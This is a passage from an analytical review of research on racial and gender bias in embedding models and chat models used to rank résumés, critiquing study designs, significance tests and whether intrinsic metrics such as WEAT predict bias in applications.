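Black men's names did worst. White men's names had the advantage over them in all 27 comparisons, and Black women's names usually did too. These figures are counts of tests rather than applicants, so the result doesn't mean that the models rejected every Black man. A small but consistent difference could produce it.

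The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. For teachers, 20 résumés with 80 names each make 1,600 copies, so the closest 10% are 160 copies of at most 20 different résumés. A standard test treats these copies as independent. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) shows how misleading a similar mistake can be in an audit of job-matching vectors. When the test treated hundreds of millions of overlapping pairs of biographies as independent, a difference of 0.0046 in average cosine had a p-value of almost 0. The result for Black men is still noteworthy because its direction never changed, but the 27 tests aren't independent of each other, since they use the same names and three closely related models.

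The overall gender result is harder to interpret. Men's names were favored more often than women's overall, but within each race women's names were favored more often than men's. Both results are possible because each comparison selects its own top 10%, but the within-race results make a general preference for men doubtful.

The preferences also didn't follow the make-up of each occupation. Women's names had an advantage in some tests for engineers, although women hold 15% of those jobs in the United States. In the 2017 study of GloVe vectors, by contrast, an occupation's closeness to female words correlated strongly with the share of women in it. Ranking whole résumés therefore doesn't simply reproduce the associations of job titles.

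### Rare names and short résumés

In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in Dolma, a text collection of 3.1 trillion tokens. Wilson and Caliskan chose this ratio to match the relative sizes of the two populations. They repeated the race tests with 40 White names that were about as common as the Black ones. Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of these tests and White names in 22.2%.

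This reversal makes the main result weak evidence of hostility towards Black people in the training text. The result still matters to applicants, because Black names really are rarer, and an applicant named Latisha who is ranked low loses an interview whatever the cause. Rarer White names like Wilbert and Aileen may also have associations of their own. Dolma is only a stand-in for Mistral's training text, which the company has not published.

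Résumé length also affected the results. When the documents contained only a name and a job title, 62.9% of race tests favoured White names and 33.3% favoured Black names. The share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, entirely because more tests favoured women. The researchers conclude that shorter résumés lead to more bias. Shorter résumés did produce more significant differences, but the additional ones mostly favoured the groups that had done worse with full résumés.

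### Comparison with employers

Wilson and Caliskan write that their results replicate real patterns of discrimination, in which Black men fare worst. Field experiments only partly support this. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment preferred White names about equally strongly among men and women, whereas the racial gap in the embedding models was much more consistent among men. Wilson and Caliskan cite Devah Pager's 2003 experiment as evidence of Black men's disadvantage, but Pager sent only men to apply for jobs, so her results can't show whether Black women fare better.

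The sizes of the effects are not comparable either, because the field experiments counted replies from employers and the embedding study counted significant tests. Employers also don't choose among dozens of copies of one résumé. Both kinds of study found that White names have an advantage when each group's names are about as common as they are in real life.

### Gender and race in newer embedding models

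Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the WEAT to embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. They compared 20 job postings that used words like "competitive" with 20 that used words like "supportive", and measured how close each was to male and female terms. The competitive postings were closer to the male terms in both models, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

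The study tested race only in the scores of chat models, not in the vectors. Six models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race but gave no name or qualifications. Half the postings used inclusive language, and the other half used phrases that can be a coded way of excluding people, such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Inclusive posting | Exclusionary posting |
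|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that exclusionary language penalises non-White candidates. Non-White candidates' scores did fall further than White candidates' scores, but they started higher. No group ended up below White candidates on average, though Mistral rated non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones. Some inclusive postings explicitly welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, so the models may partly have been following the text.

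Women received 6.72 for competitive postings and 7.53 for supportive ones, while men received 6.85 and 7.11. The study describes women's lower score for competitive postings as a penalty, but without neutral postings for comparison, the difference could equally reflect a bonus for women in supportive jobs. The embeddings and the scores also came from different models, so the study can't show that the associations in the vectors caused the ratings.

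Yadav tested six embedding models from the LaBSE and E5 families for both race and gender bias. One test checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a stereotyped continuation than to that of one contradicting the stereotype. In distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's output, the stereotyped continuation was closer in some categories, including race. This is modest evidence, because about one of the 24 comparisons would be significant by chance.

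Yadav's second test, which covered only gender, measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession. The average fell from 0.776 in the base model to about 0.59 after distillation. Yadav interprets a lower value as more bias, but it could also mean that all biographies had moved apart, including those of people of the same gender. The drop was unstable, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav corrected for the overall shape of the vector space.

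Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much gender information vectors retain by training programs to guess gender from vectors of biographies and a few details from each applicant's CV. They used 24,000 artificial applicant profiles and nine sets of vectors, four of which appear below.

| Vectors | Correct, original biographies | Correct, without names, pronouns and titles |
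|---|---|---|
| fastText, web | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Once the obvious clues are removed, vectors from OpenAI's model, the most accurate of the nine, reveal more about gender than fastText's do, so better vectors may make gender harder to hide. The researchers did not run the same test for ethnicity, although the profiles include it.

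### Gendered concepts and chat models

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether gendered concepts influence what language models write. They compiled 124 concepts, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store, and confirmed that each had the expected gender association in GloVe vectors. They then had nine models predict the gender of someone who had either shopped at such a store or only walked past it.

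When the person only walked past, the share of "female" answers for concepts associated with women was 34.8%, up from 14.2% with a neutral sentence. Across all the concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person took part. An incidental detail in an application might therefore affect a model's assumptions about the applicant, though the experiment involved no hiring decisions and did not cover race. The researchers don't report whether concepts with stronger associations in GloVe had larger effects.

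Hiring tests of chat models often find preferences that run against the stereotype. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates. It was also the only model to favour men, by 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gender gap. Models that favoured Black candidates also tended to favour women, which suggests that safety and fairness training may have shifted both preferences together.

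This shift may not extend to Black men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 audit by An and colleagues, using more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading chat models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. For Black men, these results are closer to those of the embedding models than a single score for race would suggest.

### Whether vector scores predict decisions

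Many researchers use the WEAT to judge whether vectors are safe for an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this practice in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased, trained programs on each version and measured the programs' bias. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed", and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

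WEAT scores did not reliably predict bias in either task. In the pronoun task, they correlated moderately with bias for word2vec but not for fastText. In the hate speech task, some correlations were negative. The researchers advise developers to test each application directly. They tested for gender bias and, in Spanish, for bias against migrants, but they did not test for racial bias in American English or include a hiring task.

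The WEAT may have failed partly because it measured a different bias. For example, it compared subjects like mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun task was about occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the vectors and word lists taken from each task.

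| Task | WEAT with original word lists | WEAT with matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made the WEAT a good predictor in the pronoun task, but not in hate speech detection. None of its correlations for race was significant. Even in the pronoun task, vectors with a WEAT score of zero gave a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem also occurs beyond static vectors. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports that intrinsic and extrinsic scores don't necessarily correlate across 19 newer language models, even after correcting for mismatches.

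Résumé ranking is like the pronoun task in that cosine similarity directly determines what the program selects. If a name lowers the similarity between a résumé and a job description, it lowers the applicant's rank. But the program compares two whole documents, not a name with words like "love" or "filth". Wilson and Caliskan did not report WEAT scores for their three models, so their results can't show whether a racial names test would have predicted the rankings.

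Training a program on past hiring decisions adds another source of bias. In *ConFit v2* (2025), a résumé-matching model, adding applicants' gender to the training data widened the gender gap in rankings by about 10%. Testing only the original vectors could not have revealed that increase. To establish a link between racial associations in the vectors and résumé rankings, researchers would need to vary those associations in one set of vectors, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did for gender, and record how each version ranks the same résumés.
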